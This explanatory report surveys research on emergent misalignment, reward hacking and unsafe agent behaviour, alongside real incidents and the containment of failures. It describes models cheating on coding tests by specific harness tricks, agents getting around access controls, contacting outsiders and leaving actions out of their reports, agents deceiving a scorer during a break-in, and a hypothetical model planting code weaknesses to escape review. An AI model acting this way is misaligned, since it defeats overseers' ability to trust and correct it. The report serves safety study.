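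To study whether small faults lead to worse behaviour, researchers train a model to do one minor wrong thing and then test it on something else. In an early example, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, first through flattery and later through more serious cheating. In the final test, the model could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700, although no earlier task had trained it to.

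### Hidden flaws in code

Betley and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples consisted of a request for help with Python code and an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about.

The team then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. On eight questions the team had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a longer list of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model.

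Two control conditions helped to narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so the coding examples alone were not responsible. A model fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes also behaved well in the standard tests. Insecure code seems to cause the change only when it comes from an assistant that is deceiving its user.

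The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. An assistant that slips flaws into people's code resembles a malicious character more than a helpful one, so training on such examples makes the model act more like a malicious character, even when it answers other questions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that splits the activity into about two million features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Artificially strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer. The feature therefore helps to cause the misalignment.

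The same team got similar results by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect.

However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that the effect differs greatly from one test question to another. Some of it may also not come from a malicious character. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and between 4.5 and 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Any unusual training may undo some of a model's earlier safety training.

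### Cheating on coding tests at Anthropic

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tests gets worse in other ways. This fault is more realistic than training on thousands of hidden security flaws, which no developer would deliberately do with a product.

They first made sure that the model knew how to cheat. They either trained it on invented documents about reward hacking or described the methods in its instructions. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. In these tasks, a program earns a reward by passing a set of tests, and the model could pass them without solving the problem in three ways:

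- end the program before any test runs, with the code that the grader reads as success;
- return an object that claims to equal whatever the test compares it with;
- add a file that makes the testing software report every test as passed.

The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on all six of the team's misalignment tests, although the training had never rewarded the behaviour those tests measure. The model reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and, in 12 per cent of trials of one test, tried to undermine safety research.

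After standard safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have missed the misalignment that could do the most damage.

Three remedies worked. When the team prevented the cheating, the wider misalignment did not appear. Safety training on more varied situations also helped. The third remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the team told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Adding a single line of this kind to the instructions cut the misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model cheated almost every time.

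Inoculation prompting fits the explanation based on characters, because an assistant that cheats with permission isn't misbehaving, and neither is one that writes insecure code for a lesson. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has used the method in its production training. The method stops the cheating from spreading into other kinds of misconduct, but the model still learns to cheat.

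### Mixed results from replications

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result at Redwood Research with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it instructions that described some ways to cheat. The model became more misaligned when it learned to cheat, but not when it never learned to or when the researchers had closed the loopholes. Inoculation prompting again prevented most of the increase in misalignment.

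Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even in a debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this training, which suggests that a model's stated opinion of cheating poorly predicts how cheating will change it.

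Other attempts found less misalignment. Golechha and colleagues trained several open-weight models in a replication that Jose and Stastny discuss. The models consistently learned to cheat, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. One model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 71 per cent of trials in one test, but misbehaved in only 3 to 11 per cent of trials in three others. Inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit.

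Another team let two models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, discover the cheats by themselves in a more varied set of coding tasks. Both learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. They also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks. But on the six tests from Anthropic's study, their misalignment scores stayed at about zero after training, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed beforehand. Both models were susceptible to emergent misalignment, since fine-tuning them on insecure code produced it.

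Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward hacking on real coding tasks made a model more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

Prior knowledge of the cheats might explain the difference. Anthropic's team, Jose and Stastny, and Golechha's team told their models about the cheats in documents or instructions, but the GPT-OSS and Kimi team did not. A model that has learned to recognise a trick as reward hacking may connect it more strongly with misconduct in general. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models and tasks.

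Cheating on tests can therefore lead to wider misalignment, but it does not always. Researchers are probably less likely to publish experiments that fail to find this effect, so published results may make it look more common than it is.

### Misalignment that standard tests miss

When real training data contains a few bad examples, it also contains many good ones, which should weaken the effect of the bad ones. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half the training data for six models with narrow faults was ordinary chats, and only one of the six showed significant misalignment, at 18 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 good examples after the insecure code was enough to remove the misalignment completely.

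Dubiński and colleagues, who include some of the researchers behind the original insecure-code experiment, showed that such results can be misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chats, then asked the standard questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
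|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

These models look safe when asked plain questions, but the Python format brings the misalignment back because it resembles the insecure examples. Even after further training on 10,000 ordinary chats, the models still gave misaligned answers to questions with coding cues.

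The cue can also be unrelated to code. The team fine-tuned another model on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was on a road trip.

Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. Instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment, even when they meant the opposite. Training models on their own answers or including written reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

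A model can therefore pass standard tests while some misalignment remains. The misalignment is most likely to appear in situations that resemble the faulty training. If the fault was in coding tasks, a coding agent will encounter such situations throughout its normal work.

Giving a model good principles beforehand doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the small model GPT-OSS 20b to follow a written constitution that forbade causing harm and gaming tests, then rewarded it for breaking these rules. It still learned to cheat on coding tasks and to answer harmful requests written as maths problems. It learned to answer the harmful requests more slowly than the same model without a constitution, but eventually did so about as often.

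The model reasoned that its rules did not apply before giving 92 per cent of its harmful answers. In one case it called a shiv "just a small weapon". Without the constitution, it reasoned this way before 34 per cent of them. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards of this kind could be one factor in real incidents where models broke rules they knew, including the attack on Hugging Face. Their experiment makes this plausible, but they did not study the models involved in those incidents.

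### What the rates mean for deployed models

The researchers chose training tasks with loopholes, often told the model how to use them, and then asked questions likely to bring out bad behaviour, so none of these percentages estimates how often a deployed model misbehaves. Many of the studies use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends heavily on how the answers are scored. Researchers usually use another language model to judge which answers are misaligned. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and cut-off points, the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single rate can make a loss of ability look like a change in behaviour, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways.

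MacDiarmid and colleagues did not consider their misaligned models dangerous, because ordinary tests could still detect the bad behaviour. They argued that researchers should study the problem while it is easy to see, since more capable models might cheat less visibly. Dubiński and colleagues called their experiments small-scale and artificial, but pointed out that some bad examples can get into real training data by accident.

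These are fair replies to the objection that the experiments are unrealistic, but they don't establish that cheating usually makes a model malicious. The agents in the July break-in, which mainly targeted a scorer, behaved more like the GPT-OSS and Kimi models, which became better at cheating but otherwise changed little. Even that narrower change was enough for a serious break-in.

### Agents that meet an ordinary error

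An agent can also overstep without new training, after running into a small fault in its environment. The PocketOS agent had a login problem before it deleted the database. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) at Cornell University tested this systematically in *Agent Meltdowns*. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file, and arranged for something to go wrong, without anyone trying to trick the agents.

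Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9 per cent) involved at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and used GPT-5 most. The rates below exclude 80 runs from a small trial with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, of which 53 were unsafe.

| Error | Runs with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|
| A website refuses access because of too many requests | 91.7% |
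| A file requires administrator rights | 89.4% |
| A file is missing | 80.6% |
| The system denies permission to read a file | 80.0% |
| A web page does not exist | 69.5% |
| A web page lacks the details the user wants | 14.4% |
| A program needs software that is not installed | 10.6% |

The team counted 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour, in five groups: searching far beyond the task, misreporting what happened, contacting outsiders, weakening or getting around security, and obtaining or revealing protected information. A language model labelled the runs, and experts who checked a sample agreed with it on the type of behaviour 96.5 per cent of the time.

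In one run, a user asked for an analysis of a data file on a website that kept refusing access. The agent tried several ways around the refusal and found the site owner's CV through an outside service. It took an email address from the CV and wrote to the owner to ask for the data. (The experiment's email tool only simulated sending.)

Other cases were much milder. A plan, a blocked attempt, or advice to the user to loosen a file's permissions could count as unsafe. When GPT-5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and a web page was missing, 80 of 120 runs contained a false or unsupported claim. Such claims are real faults but much less serious than getting around a security control, and the 64.9 per cent includes both.

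For comparison, the team examined 406 successful, error-free runs of the same kinds of task and found one unsafe behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. Per step, harmful actions were about 160 times as frequent in runs with an error. The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the error-free runs, because it leaves out those that failed for other reasons, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

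The agents left about half of their medium- and high-severity behaviours out of their final reports to the user. Some of these were plans or failed attempts, which might not have seemed worth mentioning. But 41 per cent of the successful actions also went unreported, so a user who read only the final answer could not correct them.

The headline rate applies only to runs in which the agent encounters an error. If an agent encountered errors in 2 per cent of its tasks (a hypothetical figure) and behaved as it did in the experiment, about 1.3 per cent of all its tasks would involve unsafe behaviour. That share would also depend on the mix of errors, because the rates in the table range from 11 to 92 per cent.

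The agents' broad access to their computers also gave them more ways to misbehave. Jha and colleagues argue that many people run agents this way, and they call their results a lower bound on what can happen in real use. This is reasonable for the range of unsafe behaviours, because they tried only seven errors, but unsafe behaviour could be less frequent in real use than in their experiments.

Better models may not solve the problem. Five of the 13 behaviours, including getting around access controls on websites, became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Giving models more time to reason did not reduce the overall rate. The team had few runs for most models, so the trend is tentative. But it is plausible, because an agent that is better at overcoming obstacles is also better at overcoming deliberate ones, such as access controls.

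Unsafe runs took more steps on average, so an operator could stop an agent after a set number of steps. The team calculated that a limit of ten steps would have prevented 20 per cent of the unsafe runs and cut short 11 per cent of the successful runs without errors. A limit of three steps would have prevented 70 per cent of the unsafe runs, but also cut short half of the successful runs.

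## What kept the failures contained, and what would make them severe

Most of these failures ended well short of catastrophe, sometimes because a person stepped in and sometimes because the system had nothing more within reach to damage.

| Case | Wrong aim or error | How fast the damage came | Who noticed, and when | What stopped it | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-ranked feeds | Clicks and comments in place of what users value | Over months and years | Publishers and researchers, after months or years | Partial changes to the ranking | Shifts in whom people followed and what they thought |
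| Facebook in Myanmar | Engagement, plus the military's misuse | Over years, then in a campaign of killing | Local groups, from 2012 | Bans in August 2018 | About 10,000 deaths (ranking's share unknown) |
| Uber in Tempe | A wrong prediction, and too much weight on avoiding false alarms | Under 6 seconds | The operator, about 1 second before impact | The impact; Uber halted its tests the next day | One death |
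| Cruise in San Francisco | A misread collision | Within seconds | Cruise; regulators learned all the facts only later | The car came to rest; California suspended its permits after 22 days | The pedestrian's injuries |
| Waymo and school buses | Keeping out of a bus's way came before staying still | One car at a time, over weeks | Police and Waymo, within weeks | An update to the whole fleet, though violations continued | Nothing known; no collisions |
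| Waymo in the power cut | More requests for help than staff could answer | Over about two hours | Waymo and the mayor, the same evening | Waymo suspended service, and crews cleared the cars | Delays to an ambulance and fire crews |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Users' approval in place of their benefit | Over days, across a huge number of chats | OpenAI, after about 3 days | A return to the old version, after about 5 days | Decisions users had already made |
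| PocketOS | Deleting storage to clear a login error | 9 seconds | The founder, afterwards | Nothing; Railway restored the data about two days later | A weekend of disrupted work |
| Gym waiting list | Moving the user up at another member's expense | One command | The user, when the agent told him | The user's objection | The other member's place, which the agent could not restore |
| Hugging Face | A higher test score | Over hours | Hugging Face, in about 2 days; OpenAI, in 9 | An unknown process, then Hugging Face's lockout | The exposure of private data |

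At Uber, Cruise and PocketOS, nobody interrupted the damage. It was over before anyone could act, and what people stopped afterwards was the next failure. Where the damage continued, the time to stop it had three parts:

time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the decision

In Myanmar, deciding what to do took almost all of the six years. OpenAI took most of the five days to notice the problem with the flattering version of ChatGPT. In the San Francisco power cut, carrying out the decision also took time because crews had to fetch the stranded cars.

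Better monitoring only shortens the time it takes to notice a failure. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the staff who received it let the test continue. In the deadliest case in the table, the company had a working off switch throughout.

### The conditions that matter

Six conditions largely account for the differences between the cases:

- damage that comes faster than anyone can notice it;
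- actions that nobody can reverse;
- wide access to data, accounts or machines;
- a common cause that makes many copies fail together;
- people or other systems that act on the output without checking it;
- a system with a reason to hide its failure.

Speed matters most when nobody can reverse the action. Railway's disaster backups limited the loss of PocketOS's records to a weekend of disruption, but a pedestrian's death is permanent, so a self-driving car has to avoid the error or catch it in time. Uber had removed two protections that might have prevented the collision, Volvo's braking system and the second employee in each car.

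PocketOS and OpenAI also lacked limits on access. At PocketOS, a token meant for web domains could delete storage, and OpenAI's sandbox left its agents a way to reach the internet. The gym's booking system didn't check whether a reservation belonged to the user cancelling it. A restriction in any of these places would have worked whatever the agent's goal, so it didn't require solving alignment first. Cars have a similar limit because they can only hit things within their physical reach.

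A feed can do almost nothing directly, so the harm depends on what readers do next. Myanmar lacked people who could safely contradict what the feed promoted. ChatGPT's users likewise acted on its flattering advice themselves. Machines can also rely too readily on an answer, as the Waymo car in Austin did when a remote assistant wrongly told it that a school bus's signals were off. A second check by someone who hadn't relied on the first answer might have helped in all these cases.

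Only the agents in the July break-in had an evident reason to disguise what they did, because they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts. Some of them made a transcript show a false command. A car gains nothing from a false log, so investigators of the Tempe crash did not have to wonder whether the software had altered its record. Concealment is especially dangerous because people take longer to notice the failure, and they can't decide how to respond until they do. Limits on access and records that the system cannot change still work when it hides its actions. Hugging Face had such records, since it recovered thousands of the agents' actions from its own systems.

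People can also have a reason to hide a failure. Cruise admitted giving federal authorities a false report, which delayed regulators.

No case met all six conditions. The July break-in combined wide access, a common cause and a reason to hide, but the agents did little that was irreversible. The Myanmar case met fewer of the conditions but was far deadlier, because irreversible harm and people ready to act on what they read were enough to make it severe. The number of conditions a case meets is therefore not a reliable measure of its severity.

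### Ten thousand agents and one shared fault

Common causes of failure deserve separate treatment because average failure rates don't reveal them. Suppose a company's customers run 10,000 agents, and each agent fails on one day in 10,000. The average is one failure a day whether the agents fail independently or all share one fault. But if they fail independently, only a few are likely to fail on any given day, whereas a shared fault would make all 10,000 fail on the same day.

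| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 a day | 1 a day |
| Days with no failure | 37% | 99.99% |
| Ten or more agents fail on the same day | About once in 25,000 years | About once in 27 years |
| All 10,000 fail on the same day | Practically never | About once in 27 years |
| Chance of five years without a failure | Practically zero | 83% |

A clean record is weak evidence that a fleet is safe from a shared failure. The last row implies that a fleet with a dangerous shared fault will probably have a perfect record for years, whereas the owner of a fleet with independent faults will have something to repair on nearly two days out of three.

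The average harm can also differ, even though the average number of failures doesn't. Suppose each failure costs $1,000 for every day until a technician deals with it, and the company has enough technicians for 50 cases a day. If the failures are independent, technicians deal with each one on the day it happens, and 10,000 failures over 27 years cost $10 million. If all 10,000 agents fail on one day, the last customer waits 200 days and the total cost is just over $1 billion. That is a hundred times as much, and about the amount of property damage that counts as catastrophic under California's law.

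This changes if the company can repair every agent at once. If a single update on the third day fixes them all, the shared failure costs about $30 million. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether one organisation controls all the copies, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Developers of open-weight models don't have that control.

Real fleets fall between the two columns. If only 1 per cent of each agent's risk comes from a shared fault, all 10,000 agents fail together about once in 2,700 years. If 100 companies have fleets like this, each with a different shared fault, one whole fleet will fail about once in 27 years. If all 100 fleets depend on the same underlying model, they may share the same fault, and then a million agents would fail on the same day.

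A trial on a small part of the fleet can catch a bad update, but it is much less useful when the common cause of the failures is outside the fleet. Thirty Waymo cars in a blacked-out city would have sent the remote assistants too few requests to cause a backlog, so a trial of that size would have missed the problem.

### How a five-second pause halted the flash crash

Stock markets had to deal with fast automated failures long before AI agents existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* by the SEC and CFTC, the federal agencies that regulate securities and futures trading.

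At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company had begun to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company used an algorithm that was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of recent trading volume. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech he gave as a senior adviser at the SEC, Berman (2010) pointed out that the algorithm had no limit on price or time.

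The algorithm used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, and it was a bad one that day. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the selling raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. For example, if 40,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the algorithm sells 3,600 in the next. If other traders then double the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, it sells 7,200, although no new buyers have arrived. Meanwhile, Berman says, offers to buy E-Minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 at 2:40, and to about 1,000 some four minutes later.

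At 2:45:28, after the price of E-Minis had fallen by more than 1 per cent in about half a second, the exchange's software stopped trading in them for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the official account quoted by Drum (2010). In testimony for CME, which runs the exchange, Duffy (2010) said the contract then gained more than 40 points, or almost 4 per cent, in three minutes.

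The original seller's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion, by the time of the pause, and it kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The exchange therefore didn't need to identify the cause of the fall before halting it. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and some people still blame deliberate manipulation. The pause is the most likely reason for the recovery because the recovery followed it so closely, but one event can't prove this, and buyers might have been about to return anyway.

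Its effect was limited to one market. *Crash Cart*, Chilton's (2010) statement as a CFTC commissioner, describes how traders who profit from price differences carried the disruption to other markets within minutes. Shares in individual companies kept falling after E-Minis had begun to recover. Procter & Gamble was down 23 per cent one minute and 36 per cent the next. According to the official findings, reproduced in part in the AI Incident Database's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 per cent away from the securities' values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000.

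Berman attributes much of this second collapse to uncoordinated pauses. Many trading firms had their own rules for stopping in extreme conditions. Each firm that stopped protected itself but also withdrew its offers to buy. The exchanges later began pausing trading in a share for everyone at once if its price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. Waymo's cars caused a similar problem in the power cut, when each car waited for safety's sake and together they blocked the streets.

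By the end of the day the indices were only about 3 per cent below the previous day's close. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, whereas a car crash can't be undone. But they let many other trades stand at badly depressed prices, so some sellers lost money permanently even though the market as a whole had recovered.

An automatic pause needs a signal that tracks the harm, such as prices in a market or the number of files an agent has deleted. When Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, a rule that paused it after 100 deletions would have acted within a quarter of a second. The same rule would have missed the PocketOS deletion, because the agent sent a single command. To catch that, the rule would also need to account for how much each command can destroy.

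A suitable signal is hard to find for some of the other failures. OpenAI tracked whether users liked the new version of ChatGPT, and that signal improved as the flattery got worse. In Myanmar, Facebook's software detected only a small share of the hate speech that the company removed in late 2017, so there would have been little data to trigger an automatic limit.

### Whether small failures predict large ones

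If small failures reliably came before large ones, counting the small ones would show when a catastrophe was getting closer. Workplace safety experts have argued about this idea for decades. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, an American pioneer of accident prevention, estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent serious ones in the same proportion.

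If Heinrich's ratio of minor to major accidents applied to AI, about two of the Loss of Control Observatory's 698 cases would be major failures, and halving the number of small failures would halve the number of large ones. Heinrich's evidence doesn't support his claim very well even for the workplace accidents he studied.

Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, tried to find the underlying data and could not. Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents between editions of his book without explanation. They all had the same cause in the first edition, were of the same kind in the second, and also involved the same person in the third. He counted as "major" any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation official, so most were not deaths or even fractures. Manuele gives the example of a building worker who falls through a hole on the tenth floor. By Heinrich's ratio,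 the worker would have a 10 in 11 chance of being unhurt.

Manuele also cites American insurance figures showing that claims for injuries at work became less frequent between 1999 and 2003, but that the drop was much smaller for expensive claims. The drop for claims of $10,000 to $50,000 was about a third as large as the drop for claims under $2,000, and the drop for claims above $50,000 was about a fifth as large. The measures that prevented minor injuries were evidently less effective against severe ones.

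Yorio and Moore tested this more directly in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (2018). They used records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to see whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table shows how much one additional event multiplied the odds of a death. The last column adjusts for the hours worked at the mine and its other accidents.

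| One more event of this kind | Odds of a death the next year | With these allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.6 | × 1.37 |
| Injury that led to lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | No clear effect |
| Injury that needed medical treatment only | × 1.19 | No clear effect |
| Reportable event without injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

Small accidents carry some information, and severe ones carry more. But most of the apparent connection disappears after the adjustments, partly because mines where people work more hours tend to have more accidents of every kind. Counts of AI incidents that don't adjust for use have the same weakness.

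The events without injury that mines had to report were also serious. They included unplanned explosions, roof falls and fires that the mines couldn't quickly put out. These near misses could have caused serious harm, but each one raised the odds of a death by only 2 per cent after Yorio and Moore adjusted for other factors.

Manuele makes an exception for frequent high-energy accidents, such as those with vehicles or electricity, because they may indicate that something severe could happen. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to high energy is wide access combined with irreversible actions. A chatbot that puts emojis in every answer is pursuing a flawed objective, but counting the emojis doesn't help anyone estimate the risk of a disaster. The gym booking did almost no harm, but it showed that the agent would override another person's claim to get its user a better place. The alert at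 OpenAI in June was an even better warning, because it concerned the same message-passing that later helped agents attack Hugging Face.

Sorting incidents by what the system did and what it could have reached therefore makes more sense than adding them all up. Sorting also has limits. The agent that gave away about $270,000 in cryptocurrency would have had to lose some 5,000 times as much to reach Stix and colleagues' threshold for loss of control, and the known incidents give little idea of how quickly failures become rarer as losses grow across that range. And a fault that all copies of a system share may cause no small incidents before they all fail together.

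### When people can still regain control

People who plan for AI emergencies classify failures by how hard it would be to regain control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) starts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". He uses "sub-LOC" for milder failures, in which people still have a straightforward way to regain control.

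He then divides the extremely costly events by cause. Some are accidental, because systems interact too quickly for people to follow or people depend on them too much to switch them off. Others are adversarial, meaning that an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents he recommends automatic circuit breakers like the one that halted E-Mini trading, and he compares a rapid chain of failures across several AI systems to a flash crash. A circuit breaker can reset quickly once the connection between the systems is broken. An adversary would adapt, so people would have to take increasingly drastic measures and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

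Nearly all the cases in the first table are sub-LOC by this classification, because the company could stop its system once it decided to. They include Facebook in Myanmar, where the result was among the worst imaginable short of a global disaster. The classification measures how hard it is to regain control, which is close to persistence, but not severity. It helps in deciding what kind of emergency plan to prepare, but not in judging how much harm a failure has done.

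The July break-in had features of both accidental and adversarial events, which Gruetzemacher accepts can overlap. The agents were trying to raise a test score and did not appear to be seeking escape from human control for its own sake. But they got around obstacles people had set up, and the keys and code they left behind let other agents regain administrator access after most of the first group had stopped. Cutting the connections between the agents would not have been enough without also removing those keys and code.

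Containment also depends on how early people detect a failure. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A failure that people could have stopped at first may be beyond their control days later, even if the system's objective has not changed.

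OpenAI could still shut down the July agents after more than a week because they ran on its own computers. If the agents had been able to copy themselves to machines outside the company, the same delay could have left OpenAI unable to shut them down.

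## Whether future failures will stay contained

In nearly every case so far, people could switch off a misbehaving AI system once they decided to. Researchers disagree about whether that will remain true. They are studying much the same failures, so the dispute is largely about what they can infer about more capable systems from a chatbot's false answers or an agent's cheating.

### What today's failures have in common

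The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023) that present failures are a useful and worrying guide to future ones. He works from two modest examples. One is ChatGPT, which in January 2023 still stated falsehoods with confidence, although OpenAI had used human feedback to train it not to. The other is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. People play to finish first, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a spot where it could collect more points by going in circles, crashing into another boat and a wall, than by racing.

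Dung draws five general features from these examples:

- Misalignment is hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect.
- It is hard to remedy, even when the developer has strong commercial reasons to try.
- It arises under different training methods.
- It tends to make a system less useful.
- Some degree of it is the default result of machine learning, and developers often get rid of it only through long trial and error.

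As AI systems improve, they find more ways to exploit a badly chosen objective. If a system is better at science than the scientists who check its work, they will struggle to tell a discovery from a convincing fabrication. Trial and error also depends on being able to correct a failure and try again, and with a very capable system people may not get that chance. If it had the wrong goal, it would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve the goal afterwards, and it might behave well until it was strong enough to resist successfully.

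Dung gives two reasons why the risk might be lower. First, companies have less reason to deploy a system that misalignment has made less useful. Second, some kinds of misalignment shrink as models become more capable, since a model that generalises better from human feedback should produce fewer of the falsehoods that raters reject. The first reason is weak when users like the misaligned behaviour, as they do with flattery.

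Later cases mostly support Dung's list. OpenAI's launch tests missed the flattery, and Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the company thought it had fixed them. His examples support the view that alignment will get harder, but they give much less support to the last part of his argument, that people will lose the ability to intervene. Neither ChatGPT nor the boat resisted correction. He bases that part on instrumental convergence, the theoretical claim that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running and gather resources. He concludes only that aligning a system with general human-level abilities might be very difficult if someone builds one in the coming decades.

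Today's failures are also limited in a reassuring way. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI who was giving his own opinion, calls this "bounded misalignment" in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). A model may do too narrow a version of a task, or break common-sense limits to finish it, but it generally doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal.

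If this holds, people can use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because a monitor with its own instructions won't collude with the model it is watching. Three monitors that each catch 80 per cent of violations and fail independently would together catch 99.2 per cent, but they might catch none if they colluded with the model.

Barak published this on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The agents involved fit his description in that everything they did served their test scores. But agents with separate tasks worked together to fool a scorer, which fits it less well. No monitor joined them, but when the outside investigators had a language model read the transcripts, it tended to adopt the agents' point of view. Developers therefore can't simply assume that monitors are independent. Barak also acknowledges that secret scheming may emerge in more capable models,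 and that even bounded misalignment could do extreme harm in high-stakes work.

### A coding model that gains permissions

Dragan expects a break in the pattern. In her view, the big risks begin when a system can pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike its training, and without that ability "I think we're okay". If she is right, a long series of mild failures says little about what comes after it. She illustrates this with a model that writes software:

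1. A company trains the model to write changes to its code. Reviewers approve changes that are efficient and pass the tests, but they miss subtle faults that appear only in use.
2. The model learns to produce changes that get deployed, instead of changes that do what people want. While a person reviews each one, these two aims lead to similar behaviour.
3. Because the model does well, the company uses it for AI research and temporarily lets it run experiments without a review of every change.
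4. The best way to get many changes deployed is now to plant a weakness in the company's code that will let the model deploy more of them later without oversight.

The model has the same goal in the fourth step as in the second. Only its permissions have changed, so its good record under review was never evidence of how it would act without review.

Dragan adds that such a model would have a reason to deceive people, because it would know that they would object. A model that honestly believed people wanted as many changes as possible would be less dangerous, since it wouldn't hide what it was doing and they would have plenty of chances to correct it.

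Listeners often ask Dragan how a model could come up with a plan that nobody had trained it to carry out. She replies that a language model learns to predict what people will do next, and people act on goals, so it may learn a rough form of planning. Later training would only have to direct that planning toward a goal. People can often monitor planning that takes place in written reasoning, but if it takes place inside the network, they may see only the resulting action. Dragan presents these as possibilities that would be hard to rule out, not as established facts about current models.

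The July agents partly met her condition, since they kept pursuing higher scores for days in circumstances nobody had planned for. But they wrote their plans down, which makes their case milder than the one she fears.

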